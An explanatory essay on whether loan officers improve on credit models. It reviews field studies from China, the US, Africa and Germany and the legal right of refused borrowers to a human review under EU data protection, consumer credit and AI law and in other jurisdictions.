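Even for car loans, the evidence has gaps. Jansen and colleagues had no data on rejected applicants, so nobody can tell which good borrowers the machine rejected. The borrowers in the top third for credit score were good risks only by the standards of a lender that charged about 19% on average. *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market* points out that studies of discrimination are scarce because car lenders have to report little about applications or loans. In the experiment, the machine's profit advantage did not vary with the racial make-up of the dealership's area, but that comparison does not show which applicants the machine rejected.

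For small business loans, Liu's officers are a poor stand-in for a banker who has known the bakery's owner for six years. They worked at headquarters, never met borrowers and had no contact with them after deciding. Fewer than 5% of borrowers came back for a second loan, and Liu excluded those who did. Other people collected the accounts and photographs, and Stein's theory predicts that dividing the work this way will discourage anyone from learning much about a borrower. Indarte raises the same doubt about the car-loan results, asking whether software would do worse where soft information matters more, as in small business lending. Neither study tested officers who see a model's recommendation before deciding. *The Value of Man in AI Man* provides field evidence on that question.

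The mortgage research explains why applications are refused but does not compare how well people and software predict default. Indarte also suggests that a higher interest rate may cause fewer defaults on car loans than on other debts, because people need their cars to get to work and so keep paying. A model that earned more by charging higher rates might therefore cause more defaults on mortgages than on car loans.

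None of these studies covers farm loans, tests a model on people with no credit record, or offers direct evidence on large business loans. The Chinese lender's maximum loan was 500,000 yuan, about $80,000.

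## The case that a borrower is owed a human review

The experiments with car loans and Chinese business loans compared results across thousands of borrowers. A refused applicant can accept those results and still want someone to look at her case. The argument for human review is that the lender owes her a hearing because its decision affects her, even if the model predicts default better than the reviewer does.

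### What a refused applicant can add

A model that ranks risks well on average will still misjudge an applicant if a stranger's unpaid debt appears on her credit record. She is usually the only person who can spot the mistake, and she will look for it only if she learns that the record counted against her.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Banks and online retailers estimate that about 6% of credit refusals are unjustified, according to *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024), the institut für finanzdienstleistungen's summary of a German study of credit bureaus. The figure is a rough guide at best, because lenders may not recognise all their own mistakes.

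Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 60 of them wrongly. If half of those 60 ask for a review, and so do a tenth of the other 940, the reviewer receives 124 cases, of which 30 are wrong refusals. That is about one in four, compared with one in 17 among all refusals, because the wrongly refused applicants were more likely to ask. Many applicants will also bring evidence that wasn't in the model's data. The reviewer therefore has an easier job than the car lender's underwriters had.

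An applicant can also explain facts that are correct but misleading. If the bakery owner missed two payments during her divorce, her credit record is accurate, but the lender may read it differently once it knows that her former husband had emptied their joint account. Liu's evidence on what officers learned by telephone gives some support for asking applicants for such explanations.

A human review also makes someone accountable for the lender's rules. If software treats a blank field as a missed payment, it may refuse hundreds of people before anyone notices, and reviewing a single complaint can expose the fault. An applicant whose refusal is upheld may still learn what to change before reapplying.

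These benefits need different amounts of human judgement. A clerk can correct a false debt and run the model again. But someone has to decide how much the divorce matters, and only a person with some authority can get a faulty rule changed.

### Why a review may not help

A right to review does not guarantee a better decision. The reviewer may spend two minutes on the file and repeat the refusal, or may approve a loan that the borrower can't repay. The legal scholar Guillem Izquierdo concludes in *Los derechos del consumidor*, an article on the EU's new consumer credit rules, that such safeguards may have only a limited effect for consumers.

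Reviews can also bring back the faults that automation removed. Busy loan officers at a major Chinese bank were quicker to reject applicants of low social status, so they would be poor reviewers of those applicants' complaints. And the people who ask for a review may be the most confident or best educated rather than those the model has treated worst.

Human reviews also cost money. On a small loan, even an hour of staff time can cost more than the bank earns. If many applicants complain, the bank may raise its prices or stop offering small loans, which would hurt the borrowers the right is meant to help.

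The objection is strong against a reviewer who only makes a new guess from the same numbers, but much weaker against one who corrects the record, considers new evidence and gives reasons. A lender could therefore owe every refused applicant a hearing without giving its reviewers wide freedom to overrule the model's risk estimate.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

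The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted the article in CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The judges read it as a prohibition in principle, which binds a lender even if no applicant invokes it. The article allows three exceptions:

- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
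- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A lender that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that national laws that authorise such decisions must provide the same protections. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

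The GDPR allows software to refuse a loan application on its own if one of the exceptions applies and a person is available afterwards to hear the complaint.

The contract exception is open to dispute, because a bank that could afford more loan officers does not strictly need software to decide on loans. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments also had doubts, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first compromise draft left out the change.

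A second draft kept the prohibition and its exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note to the national governments' negotiators. But it clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. This would make the exception easier for lenders to use, though a refused applicant could still ask for a human review afterwards.

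The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a new text.

### When a credit score is already the decision

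The SCHUFA case began when a German lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ. SCHUFA, a credit bureau, had given the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

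The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the applicant might be unable to get an explanation, because the bureau would know how it had calculated the score but would have no duty to explain it, while the lender might have the duty but not the information.

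This matters for partly automated lending because whether Article 22 covers the score depends on what the person at the bank does with it. Suppose officers at one bank refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain level, and officers at another refuse 70. The first bank resembles the one in the ruling, so Article 22 would still cover the score even if an officer signed the decision. The second bank's position is less certain, since the CJEU set no percentage. A commentary by Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal scholarship, notes that the judges relied heavily on the German court's factual finding.

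Agreement rates are an imperfect test of influence, though. An officer who studies 100 files closely and agrees with the score in 97 of them has nearly the same agreement rate as one who accepts every recommendation without reading the file. A bank that wants to show its officers really decide will also need records of what they considered.

The ruling also creates a problem for credit bureaus, which usually have no contract with the people they score. SCHUFA might rely on German law to authorise its scoring, but the German court seriously doubted that the law was adequate, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

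### What the applicant must be told

A hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know why the lender refused her. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the score that Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, and Dun & Bradstreet explained little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

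The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can state their case and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result.

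For the baker, such an explanation might be that the model put her risk of default at 9%, above the bank's 8.3% cut-off, and that without the two missed payments it would have been 5%. She would then know to bring evidence about the divorce. But the explanation covers only the facts the model used. It would not tell her that the model had no information on how she kept the shop going through a bad winter, so the reviewer also has to let her raise matters the explanation leaves out.

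Dun & Bradstreet argued that further details were a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

CK's case shows that enforcing the right can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the court's decision. The CJEU ruled on her case more than five years later, and an Austrian court still had to apply that ruling.

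### The new right in consumer credit

Consumers will have a broader right to human review when national rules under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) start to apply on 20 November 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 18 of the directive applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data. The directive therefore also covers cases where a loan officer decides after seeing a model's score.

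Suppose a bank refuses the care worker a €1,000 loan after such an assessment. It must tell her without delay that it has refused, that its assessment used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. She can then ask for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

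Article 18 also requires the lender to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other circumstances, and not to rely exclusively on credit history. This helps someone with little credit history, because the reviewer must consider more than that gap. The lender may not use sensitive personal data or data from social networks.

But the lender may provide credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who feels sorry for the care worker can't approve her loan without finding something that changes the assessment. If the reviewer approves the loan and later decides that the assessment was wrong, the lender can't withdraw the loan or worsen its terms unless the care worker knowingly withheld or falsified information.

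Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not specify the reviewer's training or authority. It also does not prevent the person who made the original decision from reviewing it. National lawmakers and regulators could fill these gaps, and their choices may matter more to a refused applicant than the wording of the right.

Some countries have been slow to pass those laws. *Consumer Credit Directive 2 (CCD2)* (2026), by the law firm A&L Goodbody, reports that member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt them, but that Ireland had still not published its legislation in May 2026. The firm expected the Irish law to follow the directive's wording closely. The delay matters because, under general EU law, a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private bank. A consumer in a country without the law might have to rely on the GDPR instead or sue the state for failing to act.

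### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI systems and how organisations use them. It classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of people, not companies, as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Some older credit models may not be covered, depending on whether regulators count logistic regression as AI.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Lenders must give this work to people with suitable training and authority. These rules require supervision of the system, but they do not entitle a refused applicant to a new hearing. A lender could arguably comply by having trained staff monitor results and intervene when something looks wrong.

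Article 86 gives individuals seriously affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a person made using the system's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. It could therefore be most useful to a sole trader whose business loan application an officer rejected based on an AI system's score. The consumer credit directive does not cover her loan, and the officer's involvement may take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

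In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on a new timetable for high-risk systems, which moved the start of the duties for credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, but it depends on the high-risk category, so borrowers can probably make little use of it before then.

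### What counts as a meaningful review

The EU's data protection authorities set out their test for human review in guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018, which the CJEU cited in CK's case. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. An employee who can only read out the refusal over the phone fails this test, as does a senior manager who signs batches of refusals without opening them.

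The test does not specify how long a review should take, but the time available limits what a reviewer can consider. Someone who must clear 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read bank statements, let alone telephone the applicant. Regulators could learn a lot by asking lenders how many files each reviewer handles and how often a review changes the outcome. It would be suspicious if reviews never changed the outcome, though no particular rate of change would prove that the reviews were good.

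Some prominent fines so far have concerned failures to explain decisions. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an announcement by Hamburg's data protection authority, reports a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which had been reduced considerably because it cooperated with the authority and worked to improve its procedures.

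Two years earlier, Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 over a similar failure to explain an automated card refusal, according to BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023). Neither fine was for a missing or careless human review. An inadequate letter is easier to prove than an inadequate review, because the applicant can show the letter to the regulator, while the bank keeps the evidence of how a reviewer reached a decision.

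### Rights outside the EU

The UK kept a version of Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. UK lenders no longer need to fit one of the GDPR's three exceptions before letting software make a significant decision, unless they use sensitive data. They must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. For a refused borrower, the practical difference from EU data protection law is therefore smaller than the looser rule suggests.

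The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and lets the government define the phrase further in regulations. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation with other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to go against it.

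Other jurisdictions differ on whether the applicant gets a person at all:

- **California:** Privacy rules that businesses must follow from January 2027 let people opt out of automated lending decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn them. However, the state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most data on personal loans but not on business loans. A sole trader may therefore have a right that a credit card applicant lacks.
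- **Quebec:** A business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must say so. On request, it must give the main reasons and let the person put her case to an employee who is able to review the decision.
- **Brazil:** People can request a review of automated decisions, including those about their credit profile. The original law required a human reviewer, but an amendment removed this, so a second automated check may be enough.
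- **China:** People can demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their rights, and can refuse to accept a decision made only by automated means.

Brazil's version could correct a false debt, possibly faster than a person would. But it offers little to a borrower whose explanation doesn't fit the form, and it gives her nobody to hold accountable.

### Sole traders, farmers and companies

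These European rights all protect individuals, but the strongest protects them only as consumers, whom the directive defines as people acting outside their trade, business or profession. According to A&L Goodbody, the directive generally covers credit of up to €100,000 and no longer has a minimum amount. It excludes loans secured on land or buildings and loans to buy land.

The table shows how the EU rules apply to five borrowers, assuming that the lender relies on an automated assessment and that the AI Act's duties for credit systems have taken effect.

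| Borrower and loan | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker, €1,000 for personal use | Yes, if software decides | Yes | Yes |
| Baker trading in her own name, €50,000 for a shop | Yes, if software decides | No, business purpose | Yes |
| Farmer trading in his own name, €40,000 for seed and fuel | Yes, if software decides | No, business purpose | Yes |
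| The same farmer, €300,000 to buy a field | Yes, if software decides | No, business purpose and land purchase | Yes |
| Baker's company, €50,000 for a shop | Not for the company, but arguable for the owner | No | Only if the system assesses the owner |

Sole traders and many farmers have more protection than the word "consumer" suggests, because the GDPR applies to information about a living person even when she borrows for business. Losing a loan that her shop depends on would surely meet Article 22's requirement of a significant effect. But if a loan officer makes a real decision after seeing the model's score, the borrower loses the protection of Article 22 and has no equivalent right under the directive.

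A baker who sets up a company loses most of these rights, though her shop, her income and the risk to her savings may be the same. Her best argument would be that the bank is still assessing her, because its model uses her personal credit history. If a low personal score led the bank to refuse her company in almost every case, that score could count as a decision about her under the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling. But OQ and CK had both applied in their own names, so neither ruling settles the point.

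The legal right to a human review is clearest for consumer loans, where the reviewer is least likely to know anything about the borrower's character beyond the file. Companies have the weakest right to one, including small companies whose owners a local banker may have known for years. American rules on refusal notices also cover companies, but they require the lender only to give reasons for a refusal, not to review it.

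The gap matters less while people still decide most business loans, and large companies can negotiate and hire advisers. But some large American banks already approve small business loans automatically, and European banks have the same reason to cut costs. If they automate these loans too, a two-person company could be refused automatically with no right to a hearing, even though its owner would have that right if automatically refused a personal credit card.

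Giving small companies the right to a human review would cost lenders less, relative to the loan, than the reviews they already owe consumers. A review that takes $300 of staff time costs 30% of a $1,000 personal loan, but 0.6% of the bakery's $50,000.

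## Whether loan officers improve on a model's recommendation

Whether a $300 review of the bakery's loan pays for itself depends on what the reviewer adds to the model's estimate. The American car lender's underwriters and the Chinese officers in Liu's study did worse than a model, but they worked without its advice. An officer who sees a recommendation first can accept it in most cases and change it only when he has information the model lacks, but he can also make a good recommendation worse.

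### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI Man*, by Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao (2026), provides the most detailed evidence on this arrangement. It studies a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small business owners. Loan officers made the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other institutions to make the final decisions with the model's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It also wanted to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information would presumably matter more.

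The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the "customer officer" who helped her apply. The loan officer makes the decision and must record the reasons for it. A successful applicant gets a credit limit and can borrow up to it when she needs money.

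The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the model. They set an average limit of 161,846 yuan (about $22,500), while the model recommended 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and lent for 25 months instead of 17. The model had advised refusing 61% of these loans.

The average loan earned the company 13,153 yuan. The researchers calculated that it would have earned 12,109 yuan on the model's terms, so the officers appear to have added 1,044 yuan, or 8.6%. The average officer in the study approved about 790 loans a year, which would bring the gain to more than 800,000 yuan per officer, probably well above an officer's salary. But on about 43% of loans, the officers' changes lowered the calculated profit.

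### How far larger loans explain the gain

Only the officers' profit is an observed figure. To calculate the model's, Chen and colleagues assumed that a borrower with a lower limit would have drawn proportionately less and would have been just as likely to default. The value an officer adds to a loan, as a share of the money borrowed, is then:

v = r − k × m

Here r is the profit per yuan on the officer's terms, m is the profit per yuan on the model's terms, and k is the model's limit divided by the officer's.

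In the study's worked example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, on which the company earned 5.93%. On the model's terms she would have drawn 50,000 and the company would have earned 6.98%. With k at 0.5, v is 5.93% − 0.5 × 6.98%, or 2.44%. The officer earned less on each yuan but counts as having added value because he lent twice as much. If he had halved the model's limit, k would have been 2 and, with the same returns, v would have been about −8%.

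A cautious officer therefore scores badly on this measure unless defaults are expensive, and at this company they rarely are. About 16% of the loans defaulted, which the company defined as a payment being more than 10 days late. But it nearly always recovered the principal, if necessary by contacting the borrower's relatives or suing, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. There were too few real losses to test whether officers reduced them.

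According to the study, the officers' gain comes mainly from larger loans. A fairer comparison would be between the officers and the same model with higher limits. Under the study's assumptions, raising all the model's limits by 27%, to match the officers' average, would have raised its profit to about 15,400 yuan a loan, well above the officers' 13,153. The actual profit might have been lower, because some borrowers might have refused larger loans at the model's higher rates and others might have defaulted. Still, the officers' average gain could have come from lending more, without any skill in judging borrowers.

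Loans that officers approved against the model's advice earned less than loans that both the officer and the model approved. Overriding a refusal was associated with a gain on the researchers' measure, but the association disappeared once they controlled for the loan's amount, interest rate and term.

The data exclude refused applications because Chinese privacy law prevented the company from keeping them. The company told the researchers that its officers rarely refuse anyone the model approves, so the model would probably have refused most of the missing applicants too. If so, their absence barely affects the comparison between the officers and the model, although the researchers can't identify any good borrowers whom both turned away. The profit figures also leave out staff and debt collection costs, which would reduce the gain if the officers' extra lending took more work to recover.

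### What helped the officers and what hurt

The researchers were more interested in when officers did better or worse than in the average. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic to identify soft information, and a language model trained on those comments then sorted the rest. The table shows how much each feature of a loan raised or lowered the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

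| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26* | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15* |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
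| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer and borrower from same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Officer behind on the day's approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| Officer asks for documents the model has used | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision close to a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |
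| Decision at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |

On 100,000 yuan of borrowing, family support is associated with a gain of 460 yuan and loans from other lenders with a loss of 1,465 yuan. These differences are modest compared with how widely the officers' contribution varied from loan to loan. Its standard deviation was 6.2 points, and the differences are equal to 7.5% of that for family support and 23.8% for loans from other lenders.

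The helpful comments contain the kind of knowledge that supporters of human judgement have in mind. One officer noted that a borrower's son might help with repayments. Another found that a borrower's debts had grown because of building work on the family home, and that the work was now finished. A model's data could include the debts but might not include the reason for them or the fact that the work was over.

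Even so, the comments may not have caused the gains. An officer who wants to lend far more than the model advised has to justify it, so he may write more and mention the borrower's family. Larger loans also raise v, so long comments and apparent gains would occur together even if the comments contained nothing useful. To check this, the researchers assumed that each borrower would have drawn the same sum under the model, up to the model's limit. Comments explaining lawsuits and cash flows still had a positive effect, but comments about family support no longer had a clear one. The researchers consider the assumption unrealistic, since borrowers with higher limits draw more, but the check is still useful because it removes much of the effect of loan size.

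The researchers attribute the loss on borrowers with other loans to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on a model even when it performs better. One officer told them that people with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model. But officers may also have trimmed loans to people already in debt, and this measure counts such caution as a loss. After accounting for the other features, the researchers estimated the loss at 1.44 points, and it fell to 0.57 when they removed much of the effect of loan size.

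The results for targets are easier to accept. The company showed each loan officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in a meeting room, and officers who were behind on their targets added less value. Loan officers also added less value in remote areas, perhaps because they seldom visited the customer officers there and so could not check whether those officers were misrepresenting applicants.

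Tired or hurried officers also added less, which agrees with the earlier credit union study by Campbell and co-authors. Campbell and co-authors measured soft information by the share of words in officers' internal reports that were about a borrower's background or the officer's own impressions. In both studies, officers had soft information but were not always attentive enough to interpret it well.

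Most of the pattern in the table remained when the researchers dropped every loan in default, so the differences can't come mainly from officers choosing borrowers who were less likely to default. They therefore provide little evidence of how well officers judge who will default, the skill that matters most to a lender who can lose the whole loan.

### When officers became answerable for defaults

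Until July 2024, the company paid the officers a salary and a bonus, and did not explicitly consider loan quality when it assessed them. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on his loans from the previous 12 months.

The last two columns of the table show that family support and business prospects became much more valuable, and that the loss on borrowers from the officer's own province shrank from 1.57 points to 0.31. One would expect this if officers had previously used personal knowledge carelessly, or to justify loans they wanted to make anyway. But the losses from falling behind colleagues, peak hours and other loans all grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that deciding became more tiring once quality counted, and that officers trusted the model less when their pay depended on the result.

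The new policy may not fully explain the result. It applied to every officer at once, so there is no comparison group, and the company separated its lending decisions from its sales department at about the same time. The researchers also had to leave out loans that borrowers had not finished repaying. This left 11,375 loans from the first half of the year and 7,115 from the second, and the remaining loans may have ended unusually quickly.

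### Suppliers who could adjust a credit limit

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of larger loans. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and waits for payment. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, an American platform that used a neural network to score their customers and recommend a credit limit for each. Staff could set a different limit, but many needed a manager's approval.

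At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. An email told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. The gap between actual and recommended credit then widened by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among the others.

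Those suppliers made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit away from the customers with the best scores, but their total lending stayed the same. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than at the other suppliers. Fewer debts went to collection agencies, and customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale. Because total lending did not change and the outcome was repayment, this study gives much better evidence than the Chinese one that people can have information a model lacks.

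Suppliers with the slider did better than the rest only on customers that were private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The platform's data apparently already covered most of what staff knew about listed companies and private ones that used social media. The slider may help with fewer customers now than in 2018, because a wider range of data is available.

The slider made repayment worse among customers with many suppliers, where staff had a reason to compete for business. Orders rose by 68% more at suppliers with the slider, so some suppliers may have accepted late payment in return for sales, though Costello and colleagues could not match orders to particular customers to confirm this. A sales manager might think the extra sales were worth the late payment, but the result shows that staff with more discretion may use it for something other than predicting repayment.

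The length of the relationship mattered less than the theory of relationship lending suggests. Suppliers departed further from the model's recommendations for newer customers than for older ones. Some said they research a customer most thoroughly at the start, when the model has few transactions to learn from. Repayment improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them.

The experiment was short, and it measured late payment more than lasting losses. It also compared suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less. Even before the slider appeared, actual credit differed from the recommended limit by about half in both groups, so the suppliers without the slider were not simply following the model. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. Finally, a supplier sees a customer's orders every month, but a bank considering the bakery's first loan has no such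 record.

### Overrides at an African bank

Most overrides at a bank are decisions to approve someone the system would refuse. Gietzen (2017), in *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment*, studied these overrides at an African bank that made loans of about $600 to very small businesses at interest rates above 60% a year. From May to August 2015, 14 of its 28 branches, chosen at random, used an automated score based on credit bureau records. The system advised approving about 65% of applications and refusing 15%. It sent the remaining 20%, including first-time borrowers, to a loan officer. Staff could override its advice if managers signed off.

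At the other branches, officers visited each business, drew up simple accounts with the owner and took the case to a credit committee. They could read the same credit bureau records but did not see the score. The trial therefore compares officers working without a score to a score that officers could override.

After allowing for each branch's location and local competition, borrowers at the scoring branches were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fall over 30 days behind at some point, against an average of 25%. Gietzen treats this as no significant change. But with only 28 branches, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 9, so the trial can't rule out a large increase in late payment. The refusal rate was also 6 percentage points higher at the scoring branches.

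Gietzen estimates that scoring was still profitable for all but the largest loans above about $100, assuming no change in defaults and a 10% saving on operating costs. On the largest loans, the bank lost more by refusing a good borrower than it saved by skipping the visit, but few of its customers wanted loans that large.

The records of overrides are more discouraging for loan officers, with little sign that they could tell which of the system's refusals to overrule. Staff at the scoring branches approved 63% of the applications that the system advised refusing. At the other branches, where staff did not see the advice, they approved 89% of the equivalent group. Of the borrowers approved in these groups, 27.1% fell behind at the scoring branches and 27.3% at the others. If staff had used the advice to weed out the worst cases, the loans they still approved should have performed better than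 that. Late payment was somewhat more common at the scoring branches in general, which may hide a little skill.

In the scoring branches, loans that staff approved against the system's advice were 5.4 percentage points more likely to fall behind than loans it had recommended. Interviews suggested that staff overrode the system because some did not trust the computer's decision and because their pay depended partly on how much they lent.

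Some overrides, however, were plainly right. The system had refused many applicants because its records wrongly showed an old loan from the bank as unpaid. Officers checked, found that the applicants had repaid these loans, and approved the new ones. This took no special insight into the applicants' character.

The other overrides may still have made money despite the higher rate of late payment, because nearly three-quarters of those borrowers never fell 30 days behind and the bank charged very high interest. A lender judging its own overrides should compare their profits with the alternative of not lending, as well as their defaults with those on safer loans.

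### Discretion at German savings banks

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Rocholl, Puri and Steffen, 2011), the largest study of discretion, reached a more neutral result using more than 1 million loan applications to German savings banks. Loan officers often used their discretion, especially for existing customers and those of medium credit quality. They relied mainly on soft information for customers without a credit history and mainly on hard information for those with one.

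The 2012 version of the study found no evidence that loans approved through discretion performed differently from other loans. If a rule would have refused these customers because they looked riskier, the officers had found good borrowers whom the rule missed. If the customers looked no riskier than average, the result shows only that discretion did no harm. In either case, these officers seem to have done better with their exceptions than the African bank's staff did, perhaps partly because they were often dealing with customers their bank already knew.

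Loan officers' knowledge of borrowers is a weaker reason to let them set interest rates than to let them decide whether to lend. *Rules versus Discretion in Loan Rate Setting* examines why banks charge similar small and medium-sized firms different interest rates. Officers' discretion mattered most for small unsecured loans and for small firms about which little information was available, which fits the idea that officers fill gaps in the records. But it also mattered more when the firm was far from the lender or when a few banks dominated the local market. Officers are unlikely to know distant firms better, and a borrower with few alternatives is easier to overcharge. Officers who can improve lending decisions may therefore still need limits on the rates they set.

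### Personal ties between officers and borrowers

Discretion over either decision creates an opening for favouritism. The clearest warning of this in the Chinese study is the loss on borrowers from the officer's own province. It was one of the largest effects, and most of it remained when the researchers removed much of the effect of loan size. They had expected officers to be lenient with these borrowers, for example by charging them less. They also argue that if a shared origin had given officers useful information, its effect would have been positive.

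The result is tentative, though, because it rests on 5% of the loans and only 24 officers. In another version of the test, which used the model's calculated profit to predict the actual profit, the effect of a shared province was zero.

A shared province is also a weak tie. Most Chinese provinces have tens of millions of people, so an officer may feel some sympathy for a borrower from home without knowing anything about her. After six years, the bakery's loan officer has both sympathy for the borrower and knowledge of her. An officer who belongs to the same small religious or ethnic community as a borrower might be able to ask about the borrower's reputation, and the borrower might be reluctant to let him down.

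Referrals, which are also personal ties, had a small positive effect in the same study. Someone who recommends a friend to a lender in China implicitly vouches for her, and so has something to lose if she doesn't repay. Until July 2024, the company's officers had little to lose from favouring people from home. When that changed, the loss on those borrowers largely disappeared. Local knowledge was also more useful in West Bengal and Maharashtra when the people supplying it had a stake in being right.

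A lender can act on this evidence without banning ties between officers and borrowers. It can ask officers to declare their ties, have a colleague decide when an officer has a personal interest, and compare how those loans turn out. A blanket ban would also exclude officers who have long known a borrower through business, and none of these studies shows that such acquaintance makes lending worse.

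### A trial that could settle the dispute

None of these studies directly compares losses on the same kind of loan when a good model decides and when officers decide after seeing its advice. A lender could make this comparison by having an officer record a verdict on every application after seeing the model's recommendation, then choosing at random whether the officer's verdict or the model's takes effect. The model would set the amount and interest rate either way, so that officers could not gain simply by lending more.

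Only disagreements would matter. Some loans would go to applicants whom the officer approved and the model refused, and others to applicants whom the model approved and the officer refused. If the officers' choices defaulted less often, the officers would know something the model had missed. The number of loans needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

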